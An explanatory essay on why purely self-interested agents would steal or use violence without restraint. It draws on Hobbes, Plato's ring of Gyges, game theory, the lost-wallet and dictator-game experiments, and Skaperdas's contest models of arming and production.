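# Why rational self-interest without constraint leads to theft and violence, and how institutions restrain it

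## What self-interest, predation and restraint mean here

Political philosophers have long discussed the claim that rational self-interest leads to theft and violence unless something restrains it, and economic theorists have studied it since the 1970s. In its simplest form, the claim is that an agent that cares only for its own good will take from others, by force or fraud, whenever it gains more by taking than by working or trading. Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known version in *Leviathan* (1651), which describes the state of nature, a condition in which no common power enforces rules. Economists call this condition anarchy. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force*, a collection of essays on the economics of conflict, identifies two early models of it. Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer (1974) described a "natural equilibrium" among people who steal from one another, and Göran Skogh and Charles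 Stuart (1982) were apparently the first to model attack and defence together. Much of the usual case for police, courts and constitutions rests on some form of this argument, so its assumptions and terms matter.

### The maximiser

A maximiser is an agent that always chooses the option it expects to best serve its own good or its own goal. Because the definition depends on what the agent expects, a maximiser can make mistakes. A burglar who breaks into a house with nothing worth stealing may have chosen well given what he knew. The definition includes goals so that it also covers agents such as companies, since it is awkward to say that a company has a good of its own.

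This argument also assumes that the maximiser gives no weight to rules as such or to other people's losses. The assumption is needed because an agent could just as well maximise something generous. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth ranked agents by how much weight they give another person's happiness, compared with their own, in a calm moment. A pure egoist, like the maximiser discussed from here on, gives it none, while a pure utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total happiness, gives it full weight. Edgeworth wrote that agents in between give it a fractional weight, which shrinks as the social distance between the two people grows.

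Three claims about self-interest are easy to confuse. The descriptive claim is that people are self-interested. The normative claim is that they ought to be. The conditional claim is that a purely self-interested agent would behave in a certain way.

Philosophers call the descriptive claim psychological egoism, the thesis that each person's only ultimate aim is her own welfare. Most philosophers reject it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002, revised 2023) describes a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. A defender of the thesis can reply that the soldier did what he most wanted to do and so served his own interest. But on that reading every deliberate act is self-interested, no observation could count against the thesis, and the soldier is exactly as selfish as one who pushes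 a comrade onto the grenade. The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues ran experiments to find out whether people who feel empathy help for some hidden selfish reason, testing the candidate reasons one at a time. Giving such people an easy way to escape their own distress did not reduce their helping, and neither did letting them believe that nobody would find out what they did. The Stanford entry grants that some egoistic explanation might survive all of these tests, but counts the results as strong evidence against the thesis.

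Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism" is a weaker but better description. It holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when friends, family or a favourite cause would benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this empirically plausible. Hirshleifer held a similar view. He thought that unselfishness exists but should not be counted on, and he put little trust in experiments with small or hypothetical stakes.

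The normative claim comes in two forms. Ethical egoism is the view that a person morally ought to do whatever maximises her self-interest. Rational egoism is the view that she has reason to do so. The argument about theft depends on neither. Someone can believe both that a maximiser would steal and that stealing would be wrong, as Hirshleifer did when he wrote that a person can succeed "materially, though certainly not morally" by stealing or defrauding.

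The argument concerns only the conditional claim that people who rationally pursue nothing but their own interest will steal and use violence if nothing restrains them. Batson's helpful subjects do not refute this claim, because they were not pursuing only their own interest, and proving it would not show that actual people are thieves. Evidence about motives does help show how often the claim applies. If Kavka is right, it applies fairly often in dealings between strangers with a lot at stake, and seldom within a family. Edgeworth also distinguished the assumption of self-interest from a description of actual people. He called it the first principle of economics that self-interest alone moves every agent, but he thought the actual man of his century was "for the most part an impure egoist".

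The definition is stricter than psychological egoism in one respect, because it rules out weakness of will. A man who aims only at his own welfare but spends the rent money on drink still fits psychological egoism, but he is not a maximiser.

### Making and taking

Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist and sociologist, wrote in his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906) that people direct their efforts either to producing or transforming goods, or to "the appropriation of goods produced by others". According to *Property and power*, a unit of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, Pareto wanted economists to study conflicts over who gets what, including the time and resources that go into them.

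Hirshleifer developed Pareto's sentence into a general scheme with two main ways of making a living: production and exchange, and predation and conflict. Each has its own technology, since tilling land takes different skills from capturing or defending it. For an economist, the most important difference is that production and exchange add to a society's wealth, whereas predation and conflict only move wealth from one holder to another and use some of it up in the struggle. Even peaceful people have to take predation into account. A farmer who would never rob anyone still has to consider, before planting, whether he will be able to keep the crop.

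Production and exchange mean getting what one wants by making it or by trading for it with consent. Predation means getting what others have without their free and informed consent, by force or by fraud. This is narrower than Hirshleifer's "predation and conflict", which also includes strikes, lawsuits and back-biting for a promotion. A strike may cost an employer a great deal, but it is not predation in this sense because the workers are withholding their own labour.

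A generation before Pareto, Edgeworth drew a similar distinction based on consent. He called self-interested action with the consent of those it affects "contract" and action without their consent, "in wide senses", "war". His examples of war are a general or a fencer making a move and a dealer who lowers his price without asking his rival. The dealer hurts his rival but takes nothing the rival owns, since the customers were always free to go elsewhere. Much of Edgeworth's "war" is therefore ordinary competition, and predation is only a part of it.

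Edgeworth mentioned war but set it aside when he analysed exchange between two people, stipulating that goods change hands only by consent, and "not *e.g.* by violence". Most later economists made the same assumption without stating it, which Stergios Skaperdas criticises in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus* (2003). The *Homo economicus* of the textbooks is rational and self-interested, yet he bargains ruthlessly over a price and never considers robbing the other party. Skaperdas describes him as ruthless inside a "bubble of sainthood". In his example, Robinson and Xena share an island. Robinson has fish, Xena has coconuts, and the standard question is at what price they will trade. But Xena is a warrior princess, and she could attack Robinson and take his fish instead. If Robinson expects this, he will put less effort into fishing and more into defending himself or producing goods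 that are harder to steal, so even the possibility of robbery changes what people produce.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the point more sharply in *Brad DeLong Makes a Wishful Mistake* (2010), a contribution to a dispute among academic bloggers. In the standard models of a market economy, each agent cares about its own consumption and about nothing else. Such an agent would have no objection to pillage. If it does not pillage, Shalizi argues, there are only two possible reasons: the modeller left pillage off the list of options, or the agent fears some stronger power. (A reader pointed out to him that real sociopaths take more interest in other people than this, usually in the form of cruelty, and he conceded it.)

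The complaint seems right about the basic model of exchange, which is where the idea of harmless self-interest comes from, but it is weaker against what economists have done since. Brad DeLong, the economist whom Shalizi was answering, replied to critics that economics students now hear a lot about bargaining experiments and the rule of law. Hirshleifer also acknowledged that economists had studied crime, litigation and labour disputes, though as scattered topics outside the central theory. A newer unit of the same online textbook, CORE Econ's *The rules of the game*, includes forced labour in its model of a landowner and a worker.

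### Force, fraud and what holds them back

Predation fails the test of free and informed consent through force or fraud. A man who hands over his phone at knifepoint is forced to do it, even though he knows what he is giving up. A woman who buys a used car after the seller has wound back the mileage counter signs freely, but the seller has defrauded her by hiding the car's true mileage. Pickpockets and burglars usually neither threaten nor lie. Their thefts belong with force because they bypass the owner's will altogether.

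A restraint is anything that keeps an agent from predation, and it can be internal or external. An internal restraint is a motive, such as conscience or sympathy, that keeps the agent from predation even when it would gain from it. Someone acts on an internal restraint when they take a box of eggs from an unattended farm stall on an empty road and leave the right money. An external restraint is anything outside the agent that reduces what it would gain from predation or increases what it would lose, such as retaliation, lost trade or punishment. A shopper responds to an external restraint when they want to pocket a pair of headphones but put them back after seeing the camera over the door.

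Internal and external restraint can look alike from the outside, since in both cases nobody steals. The difference shows when the external restraint is removed, which is why Batson's trick of promising people secrecy was a sensible test. A person who expects to feel wretched after stealing has, in a sense, a selfish reason not to steal. Guilt still counts here as an internal restraint, because it comes from the agent's own conscience, which the argument's maximiser lacks. Of Shalizi's two reasons why a model agent might not pillage, only the fear of a stronger power is a restraint in this sense, and it is external. In his example of fraud, a computer company with purely self-interested motives would trick its customers out of their passwords if it expected to make enough money and get away with it.

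An institution is a lasting set of rules together with whatever gets people to follow them. CORE Econ defines institutions as the written and unwritten rules that govern what people do in a joint project and how they divide the product. The definition used here also covers rules that govern strangers with no common project, such as a law against burglary. It explicitly includes what gets people to follow the rules, because a rule that nobody has any reason to obey does not restrain anyone.

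The textbook's example is a pirate ship, the *Royal Rover*. Its articles gave every man a vote, banned gambling for money, and fixed the shares of any captured cargo: two each for the captain and the quartermaster, one and a half for the gunner, and one for an ordinary sailor. On most pirate ships of the time, the crew elected the captain and could vote him out. A hostile observer admitted that such men were "strictly just among themselves". They lived by robbing everyone else, so an institution can restrain predation inside a group without protecting those outside it.

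### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma shows why self-interested agents can end up in a fight that none of them wants. The game is named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, but here the players are two neighbouring farmers, A and B. Each must decide whether to stay peaceful or raid the other's farm, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each farmer.

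| | B stays peaceful | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| A stays peaceful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A raids | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B stays peaceful, A gets 5 by raiding and 3 by staying at home. If B raids, A gets 1 by raiding back and 0 by doing nothing. So raiding is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. Two maximisers therefore both raid and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. The totals fit Hirshleifer's description of predation, since the farmers have 6 between them when both are peaceful, 5 when one raids the other, and 2 when both raid. Only the order of the payoffs matters in a single meeting, so CORE Econ's example of two farmers choosing how to control pests, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, has the same result.

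The payoffs in the table show how strong each kind of restraint must be to prevent a raid. Suppose A has some sympathy for B and, following Edgeworth, counts B's payoff at half the value of its own. Raiding a peaceful B is still worth 5 to A, while peace is worth 3 plus half of 3, or 4.5, so A raids. A leaves a peaceful B alone only if the fraction is above two thirds, which is a lot of sympathy to expect between strangers. An external restraint changes A's own payoff instead. If A is certain to lose more than 2 in penalties for each raid, peace is its better choice whatever B does, even without sympathy.

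An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. In the table, the only equilibrium is for both farmers to raid. A farmer who stopped while the other kept raiding would drop from 1 to 0. Both would be better off if neither raided, but that is not an equilibrium, because either farmer could then go from 3 to 5 by raiding.

The table describes one meeting, but neighbours usually meet again. To compare a gain today with a loss later, economists use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a benefit one period away to get its value today. At a factor of 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 now, and the same benefit in two years is worth 8.1. A more patient agent has a higher factor. Edgeworth took such a factor from his fellow economist William Stanley Jevons, and he thought it would reach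 1 only in an ideal limit, since people value a pleasure less merely because it is in the future, even when they have no doubt that it will come.

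## The argument that an unconstrained maximiser takes by force or fraud

The two farmers in the prisoner's dilemma raid each other because of the particular payoffs they face. A more general argument reaches a similar result for any agent that cares only about its own good. It has four premises:

1. The agent does whatever it expects to serve its own good best.
2. Other people's losses and broken rules count for nothing with it in themselves.
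3. Other people hold things that would serve its good.
4. Taking those things by force or fraud is sometimes cheaper than making or buying them, even after allowing for the risk.

It follows that the agent sometimes takes what other people hold, and does so whenever taking serves it best.

The words "in themselves" in premise 2 matter because a maximiser ignores rules and other people's losses only where they make no difference to its own good. It takes account of a parking rule if breaking it brings a fine, and of a neighbour's bankruptcy if the neighbour is its best customer.

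### The taking rule

Premise 4 compares costs, and a simple rule sets out the comparison. A maximiser takes when

gain > effort + expected penalty + lost future dealings.

The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. Lost future dealings are the trade and help that other people will withhold once they learn what the agent did, weighted by the discount factor because they come later. The gain is the lesser of what the thing is worth to the agent and what the agent would have to give up to get it honestly.

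Suppose a bicycle is worth $400 to a maximiser and a shop sells the same model for $300. Stealing one from outside a station saves him the $300. He values the effort of cutting the lock at $20, and he expects to lose $50 in later dealings. He also thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and paying $1,000, an expected penalty of $100. The costs come to $170, so he steals the bicycle. If the police start watching the station and the chance of being caught rises to 25 per cent, the costs come to $320 and he buys from the shop instead, though he is no more honest than before. A seller who winds back a car's mileage counter makes the same calculation, with the extra money from the buyer as the gain.

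The conclusion is conditional because premise 4 holds only on some occasions. A maximiser who never meets such an occasion may live a blameless life, and any maximiser leaves people alone when they have nothing he wants.

The argument does not depend on malice. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, an essay on spite, describes an experiment called the Joy of Destruction game, in which two players receive $10 each and may pay $1 to burn $5 of the other's money. A maximiser would never pay, but some real people do. Sebastian Prediger and colleagues found that 40 per cent of herders from poor rangeland in southern Namibia burned their partner's money, against about 23 per cent from better land. A maximiser would do less harm than the herders in this game, but he also would not pay anything to avoid hurting someone. If he can sell a stolen copper pipe for $20, he takes it even though the leak will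 do $30,000 of damage to the house, because the owner's loss does not count in his decision.

### The ring of Gyges

Book II of Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, contains a story about a man who can take what he wants without being caught. Plato's brother Glaucon tells it because he wants Socrates to prove that justice is worth having for its own sake, so he makes the case against justice as strongly as he can. The man is an ancestor of Gyges and works as a shepherd for the king of Lydia. After an earthquake opens a chasm in the pasture, he climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He later discovers that he becomes invisible when he turns the ring's setting towards his palm, and visible again when he turns it back. He gets himself sent to the court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

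Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He claims that both men would steal from the market, walk into any house and kill whomever they liked, so nobody could tell them apart by their conduct. On this view, people behave justly only because they cannot do wrong safely. He says law arises for the same reason, since people lose more by suffering wrong than they gain by doing it, and those too weak to do wrong without suffering it agree to forbid both.

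With the ring, a thief faces no expected penalty and loses no future dealings, and most thefts become easier, so its owner almost always gains more by taking than by buying. Like the promise of secrecy that Batson gave his subjects, the ring removes external restraint but leaves internal restraint untouched. The argument requires only that a maximiser would steal if he had the ring, which is a much weaker claim than Glaucon's about people in general.

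Socrates eventually answers that injustice ruins the order of a person's soul, so the thief harms himself whether or not anyone sees him. He accepts that people pursue their own good but disagrees with Glaucon about what that good is. In effect, he adds to the taking rule a harm that the ring cannot prevent. Someone whose soul works as Socrates thinks would therefore have a selfish reason not to steal, but a maximiser whose good consists of wealth, comfort and safety would not have that reason.

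### Hobbes on the causes of quarrel

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes a state of nature in which everyone can see who did what, but no common power exists to punish anyone. He starts from the premise that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in prudence, and offered as half-joking evidence that everyone is content with his own share of it. This rough equality gives everyone some hope of getting what they want by force, and leaves nobody strong enough to feel safe.

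Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Someone who plants or builds can expect a group to come and take what he has produced, and perhaps his life or liberty too. The invaders then face the same danger from the next group. This is the four-premise argument without legal penalties, so an attacker has to fear only the victim's resistance and later attacks from others.

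Diffidence is the more original part of the chapter, because it gives people a reason to attack even when they do not want what others have. Hobbes thought the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", overpowering others by force or trickery before they can do the same. Because some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, those who would be happy to stay "at ease within modest bounds" could not survive for long if they only defended themselves.

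An example with numbers helps to explain why. Suppose a farmer wants mainly to keep his own land, and would do worse by attacking a peaceful neighbour than by leaving him alone. These are the farmer's payoffs:

| | Neighbour stays peaceful | Neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer stays peaceful | 4 | 0 |
| Farmer attacks | 3 | 1 |

Here the farmer's best choice depends on what he expects his neighbour to do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where raiding is better whatever the other side does. He prefers peace if he is sure his neighbour will keep it, since 4 is more than 3, but prefers to attack if he is sure an attack is coming, since 1 is more than 0. If he is unsure and gives an attack the probability *q*, staying peaceful is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average and attacking is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, so he attacks once *q* is above one half.

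That is a lot of suspicion, but the threshold falls quickly when a surprise attack would be a disaster. If the farmer would probably lose his life, and the 0 in the table becomes −10, he attacks once *q* is above one twelfth, or about 8 per cent. His neighbour may be just as moderate, but if he understands the farmer's reasoning, he has reason to worry that the farmer will attack out of fear. A few real conquerors in the district could set off fighting among people who would have preferred peace.

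Fear can also drive people who are not maximisers to violence. Someone who would never rob a neighbour may still strike first if he believes his family is about to be killed, and Hobbes remarked that people generally allow this. So Hobbes's explanation of violence does not depend entirely on premise 2.

Glory fits the argument less well. Hobbes used the word for a person's wish that others value him as highly as he values himself, and he said that it makes people fight over "trifles", such as a word or a smile. An indifferent maximiser would not care about a smile. It might still answer an insult with violence to deter others from anything worse, and Hobbes wrote that people who punish contempt hope to impress others "by the example".

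Hobbes counts as war the whole time that people are known to be ready to fight, much as bad weather includes the dry hours between showers. Nobody can count on keeping what they produce, so nobody farms, builds or trades much. He also holds that nothing in this condition is unjust, because without a common power there is no law. He therefore doesn't need to assume that people ignore property rules, since he thinks none exist yet.

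Hobbes replied to readers who doubted his account of human nature that they locked their doors at night and their chests even at home, although they had laws and armed officers to protect them. The reply is weaker than it looks, because a lock is worth its price even if only one passer-by in a thousand is a thief. Locks are evidence that people expect some theft, not that most people are thieves. Hobbes also asserted, without giving evidence, that native peoples in many parts of America lived in the condition he described, though he conceded that the whole world never had. His comparison with civil war is better, since it concerns the same people before and after the common power breaks down. He also pointed to kings, who keep forts, guns and spies on their borders because nobody stands above them.

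### Whether people fit the premises

A lost wallet is about as close to Glaucon's ring as experimenters can easily get, because the finder can keep it at little risk and returning it takes some trouble. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues reported handing in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant went to the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel, police station or similar place, said he had found the wallet around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case holding a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the owner's name and email address, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

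A maximiser would report a wallet only if it expected a reward worth more than the contents and the trouble of reporting it. Classic economic models (Cohn and colleagues cite Gary Becker's 1968 paper on crime) also imply that honesty should fall as the sum at stake rises, but it rose. Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money, and the rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team added a third version with $94.15 inside. Reporting there rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the small sum and 72 per cent with the large one.

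The researchers checked several selfish explanations for the effect of money. Security cameras, bystanders and variation in American states' laws on lost property did not meaningfully change the effect. More than 98 per cent of the money was still in the wallets that the team collected, so employees were not keeping the cash and returning the rest. People in a survey did not expect a larger reward for returning a fuller wallet.

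Cohn and colleagues explain the result by two motives. One is concern for the owner. When they left out the key, which is useful only to the owner, reporting fell by 9.2 percentage points. The other is "theft aversion", the discomfort of seeing oneself as a thief. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, but the key did not reliably change this feeling. Few people predicted the result. The 299 members of the public surveyed predicted that reporting in the United States would fall from 73 to 55 per cent as the sum rose from nothing to $94.15, and 279 academic economists predicted a small fall.

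The study cannot show what people do with wallets they find on the street, as Scientific American pointed out. The employees were at work, facing someone who had apparently just chosen to be honest. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that they may have followed his example. Failing to send an email is also not the same as theft. Employees ignored 60 per cent of the wallets with no money in them, presumably because many employees were busy or did not care.

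This last problem was central to a dispute about China, which had the lowest reporting rate in the original study. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement*, repeated the experiment there and also tried to recover the wallets. People emailed the owners at about the same rate as in the original study, but the team recovered about 78 per cent of the wallets. They argued that people in more collectivist places tend to keep a lost wallet safe instead of contacting the owner.

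Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, three of the original researchers, disputed part of this in *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*. They note that money again made employees more likely to send an email. The Chinese team found the opposite pattern when it counted only wallets that came back with everything inside, but a wallet that never held money cannot come back with money missing. In 10,000 simulated experiments in which money had no effect on honesty, this flaw alone produced a statistically significant result 41 per cent of the time, when the rate should have been 5 per cent. Tannenbaum and colleagues also ran 4,400 versions of the analysis linking collectivism to wallet recovery and found no significant link in any. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023) replied for the Chinese team in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al*.

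The recovery figures matter more to the argument about theft than the dispute over collectivism, which has little bearing on it. The figures mean that many employees who never wrote to the owner had not stolen anything. Money was missing from about 10 per cent of the recovered wallets that had contained some.

Later work in China suggests that fear of scams may explain part of the effect of money. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China...*, asked 1,052 people online how they would react to different wallets. Respondents were more suspicious of a scam when the wallet held no money than when it held a lot. A maximiser could also ignore an empty wallet out of such caution. In a field experiment, Hung and colleagues let finders contact the owner through WeChat, a messaging app that most people in China use far more than email, and 59.3 per cent did so. None of these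 wallets held money, so the experiment did not retest its effect.

The wallet study tests whether people keep property that comes into their possession, while an experiment by the economist John List, reported in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), tested whether they would take money that already belonged to someone else. List adapted the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide some money and the other must accept the result. Most dictators give something away, and many economists had taken this as proof that people care about others' welfare. List gave every student $5 and each dictator another $5. In the standard version, dictators could only give. In the second they could also take $1 from the other player, and in the third they could take up to $5. The fourth also let them take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money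 by sorting mail for half an hour.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give, or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A negative amount means that dictators took more than they gave. A maximiser takes as much as it can in every version. When dictators could take up to $5 of unearned money, at least half came close to this by taking $4.50 or more. List concludes that much of the usual giving comes from the situation. A person who has just received money from an experimenter, and is then asked about sharing it, feels that giving nothing would look bad. Giving nothing starts to look decent when the person could also take money. List notes that Nicholas Bardsley had found a similar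 pattern in an earlier experiment.

The version with earned money is the most useful test of premise 2, which combines indifference to other people's losses with indifference to rules. The other player stood to lose the same $5 whether or not anyone had earned it. Yet only 13 of the 47 dictators took anything when the money was earned, and 66 per cent neither gave nor took. A rule against taking what someone has worked for explains the difference better than sympathy for the person losing $5, which should have been about as strong in both versions. Theft aversion in the wallet study also suggests that people are not indifferent to rules.

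In *The Evolution of Morality and the End of Economic Man*, the economist Hodgson (2013) makes the same distinction between morality and altruism. He argues that most people refrain from murder because they think it wrong, and would still refrain in a country that did not punish it. He offers this as an observation about ordinary life and does not test it. The two experiments give his claim some support, though at much lower stakes.

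Premise 2 is therefore false of many people, at least when the sum is under $100 and the owner has a plain claim to it. Premise 1 is also false as a description, since an employee who writes to a stranger about a wallet full of cash is not doing what best serves her own good. This evidence does not refute the conditional claim about maximisers, or show that ordinary people are safe from each other when nothing restrains them. List's recipients could not hit back or take first, whereas in laboratory anarchies everyone can take from everyone else. A mostly honest society also still has to deal with the exceptions, which is one reason for David Hume's maxim that laws should be designed as if every man were a knave.

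### Whether reason requires counting other people

Another objection to premise 2 concerns what reason demands rather than how people behave. Immanuel Kant argued in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that an agent who gives others no weight is reasoning badly. In one of his examples, a man who needs money commits fraud by borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he cannot keep. Kant argues that the man could not want everyone in need to do the same, because nobody would then believe such promises and his own trick would fail. The man relies on other people to follow a rule from which he excuses himself.

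Kant also objected that the man uses the lender merely as a means to his own ends, since the lender could not agree to the plan if he knew about it. This objection covers robbery as well as fraud, and it is close to the test of free and informed consent that defines predation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces contractualism, a modern school of thought, to Kant. Contractualists hold that rationality requires respect for persons, and that moral principles must therefore be ones that people can justify to each other.

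A maximiser can answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that it made a false promise because it expected to profit, and never claimed that everyone should make false promises or that it had a right to make one. According to Hodgson, the philosopher Richard Hare held that anyone who says what a person "ought" to do must accept the same judgement for everyone in a relevantly similar situation. By that principle, a thief risks contradicting himself only if he claims a right to steal.

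Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason finds the means to our ends but cannot condemn the ends themselves. On his view, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no mistake in reasoning. Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume or Kant was right.

If Kant was right, the maximiser is irrational and "rational self-interest" is a poor name for its motive, but it still steals. To prevent the theft by argument alone, a Kantian would also have to show that an agent who recognised the flaw in its reasoning would stop. A maximiser might understand the *Groundwork* perfectly and use it only to predict what honest people will do.

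### Hampton's dilemma

If Hobbes's people cannot count on conscience, they need another way out of the war, so he proposes a contract in which everyone agrees to obey a sovereign. Jean Hampton argued in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) that whatever caused the war will also wreck the contract. If the cause was passion, such as greed and fear, people will be just as greedy and afraid the day after they agree, so they will be unable to keep their word. If the cause was reason, the same calculation that leads both farmers in the prisoner's dilemma to raid will lead people to break the contract, even though they are able to keep it.

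Under the taking rule, a promise not to steal changes neither the gain from stealing nor the effort. It affects a maximiser's choice only if breaking it brings a larger penalty or the loss of future dealings. Hobbes recognised this, writing that nothing "is more easily broken than a man's word" and that contracts bind people only through "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". In his theory, the sovereign is supposed to create this fear. But a sovereign can punish only if enough people already obey its orders, and Hampton's problem applies to their obedience too.

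David Gauthier's proposed solution, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), was for self-interested agents to train themselves to keep their agreements with others who do the same, without recalculating each time. He argued that this would serve their interests because people with this disposition can trust one another and cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many commentators doubt that this works, and Michael Moehler objects that it assumes morality in the account of reasoning that was supposed to produce it. An agent who had made the change would no longer fit premise 1 when it had a chance to steal, since it would pass up profitable thefts. Whether a maximiser has good reason to make the change is close to the question Hobbes raised with his "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hampton doubted that people could keep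 such agreements without some natural inclination to morality, which the wallet study suggests many people have.

Hampton's argument is weakest where the war comes from distrust. She counts fear among the passions that outlast the contract, but the moderate farmer's fear depends on how likely he thinks an attack is, and that estimate can change. He wants peace as long as he expects his neighbour to keep it. If a contract lowers his estimate of the chance of an attack from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, he has a selfish reason to stay at home even when a surprise attack would kill him. Hobbes's second law of nature is conditional in the same way. People should give up their right to everything when others are willing to do so too, but anyone who gives it up alone makes himself prey. But a neighbour who plans a raid also gains by signing, since a signature makes him look harmless. The farmer therefore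 needs better evidence than the contract before he can safely leave his land unguarded.

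## What happens in a group where everyone is free to take

A farmer who cannot leave his land unguarded has to decide how much time to spend guarding it. The tables for the two farmers left out this decision because each farmer could only attack or stay peaceful. The decision is central to Skaperdas's model, in which Robinson the fisherman and Xena the warrior princess live on an island. Both are maximisers, and no rule protects what either produces.

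### Arms and shares

Suppose each of them has 100 days of work to spend. (Skaperdas uses algebra, and the numbers here are only an illustration.) They can spend each day either on producing food or on arms, which include anything that helps them seize or keep food, such as making spears, building fences and standing guard. When the work is done, either can take any of the food on the island, and how much each gets depends on their arms.

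Economists call a formula that turns arms into shares a contest success function. In the simplest version, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, a side's share is its own arms divided by the arms of both sides together. If *g*₁ stands for one side's arms and *g*₂ for the other's, the first side's share is

*g*₁ / (*g*₁ + *g*₂).

If Robinson spends 60 days on arms and Xena spends 40, he gets 60 per cent of the food. The 60 per cent can instead be his chance of winning a fight in which the winner takes all the food. In Skaperdas's model, each side gets the same amount on average under either interpretation, so his results hold whether the two fight or bargain under the threat of a fight.

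### Two equally productive people

Suppose Robinson and Xena each produce one meal per day of work. If neither spends any time on arms, they produce 200 meals and eat 100 each. This is not an equilibrium, because if Xena has no arms, Robinson can spend one day making a spear and take all 199 meals they produce.

In equilibrium, each of them spends 50 days on arms. The table gives Robinson's results when Xena does so.

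| Robinson's days on arms | Total meals | Robinson's share | Meals Robinson eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0% | 0 |
| 25 | 125 | 33% | 42 |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 75 | 75 | 60% | 45 |
| 100 | 50 | 67% | 33 |

More arms give Robinson a larger share of a smaller total. Up to 50 days, the larger share is worth more to him than the lost food, and after that it is worth less. In general he eats *g*₁ / (*g*₁ + *g*₂) × (200 − *g*₁ − *g*₂) meals, and by calculus his best choice satisfies (*g*₁ + *g*₂)² = 200*g*₂. Xena's best choice satisfies the same equation with *g*₁ and *g*₂ swapped, and both equations hold only when each spends 50 days.

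They therefore eat 50 meals each instead of the 100 they could have produced, even though they never fight. Agreeing to arm less does not solve the problem. If they both promise to spend only 10 days on arms, each can expect 90 meals, but each does better by breaking the promise if the other keeps it. If Xena spends 10 days, for example, Robinson does best by spending about 35, which gets him 121 meals and leaves her with 34.

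Fighting would also destroy some of the food, so both sides would rather divide it in proportion to their arms, at least if they care only about the present. Skaperdas also shows that two patient rivals may prefer to fight, since the winner gets the island to itself afterwards. In this model, peace is no evidence that people are safe from each other, and it can be nearly as wasteful as war.

Estimates of the cost of real conflicts often leave out this kind of waste. Skaperdas cites work by Hess and Pelz, who put the direct cost of conflict in countries such as Guatemala and Ethiopia at between 13 and 44 per cent of consumption. Those figures exclude spending on defence and security, and the investments people never made because of the danger.

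The waste grows with the number of competitors. If ten equally productive people contest a common stock of food under the same formula, each spends 90 days on arms and eats 10 meals. This probably overstates the problem for real groups, where people can form alliances, hide what they have, and avoid fighting everyone else at once.

The result also depends on the formula for dividing the food. In Tullock's version, the shares depend on the ratio of the two sides' arms, so someone with no arms loses everything to someone with a single spear, and total disarmament can never last. Economists also use a version in which the shares depend on the difference between the two sides' arms. An unarmed side then keeps part of the food, and two maximisers may both stay unarmed if a small lead in arms brings little advantage. Whether everyone arms therefore depends partly on weapons, walls and terrain,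 as well as on self-interest.

### When one side is more productive

Now suppose that Robinson produces four meals a day and Xena still produces one. Under secure property, he would have 400 meals and she would have 100. These are the results when both are free to take:

| | Secure property | Free to take |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson's days on arms | 0 | 42 |
| Xena's days on arms | 0 | 83 |
| Total meals | 500 | 250 |
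| Meals Robinson eats | 400 | 83 |
| Meals Xena eats | 100 | 167 |

Xena now eats twice as much as Robinson, although he produces 233 of the 250 meals. This is because the island loses four meals for each day Robinson spends on arms, but only one for each day Xena does. He therefore does better to keep fishing, even though he loses much of the catch, and she does better to arm. In economists' terms, the less productive side has a comparative advantage in grabbing.

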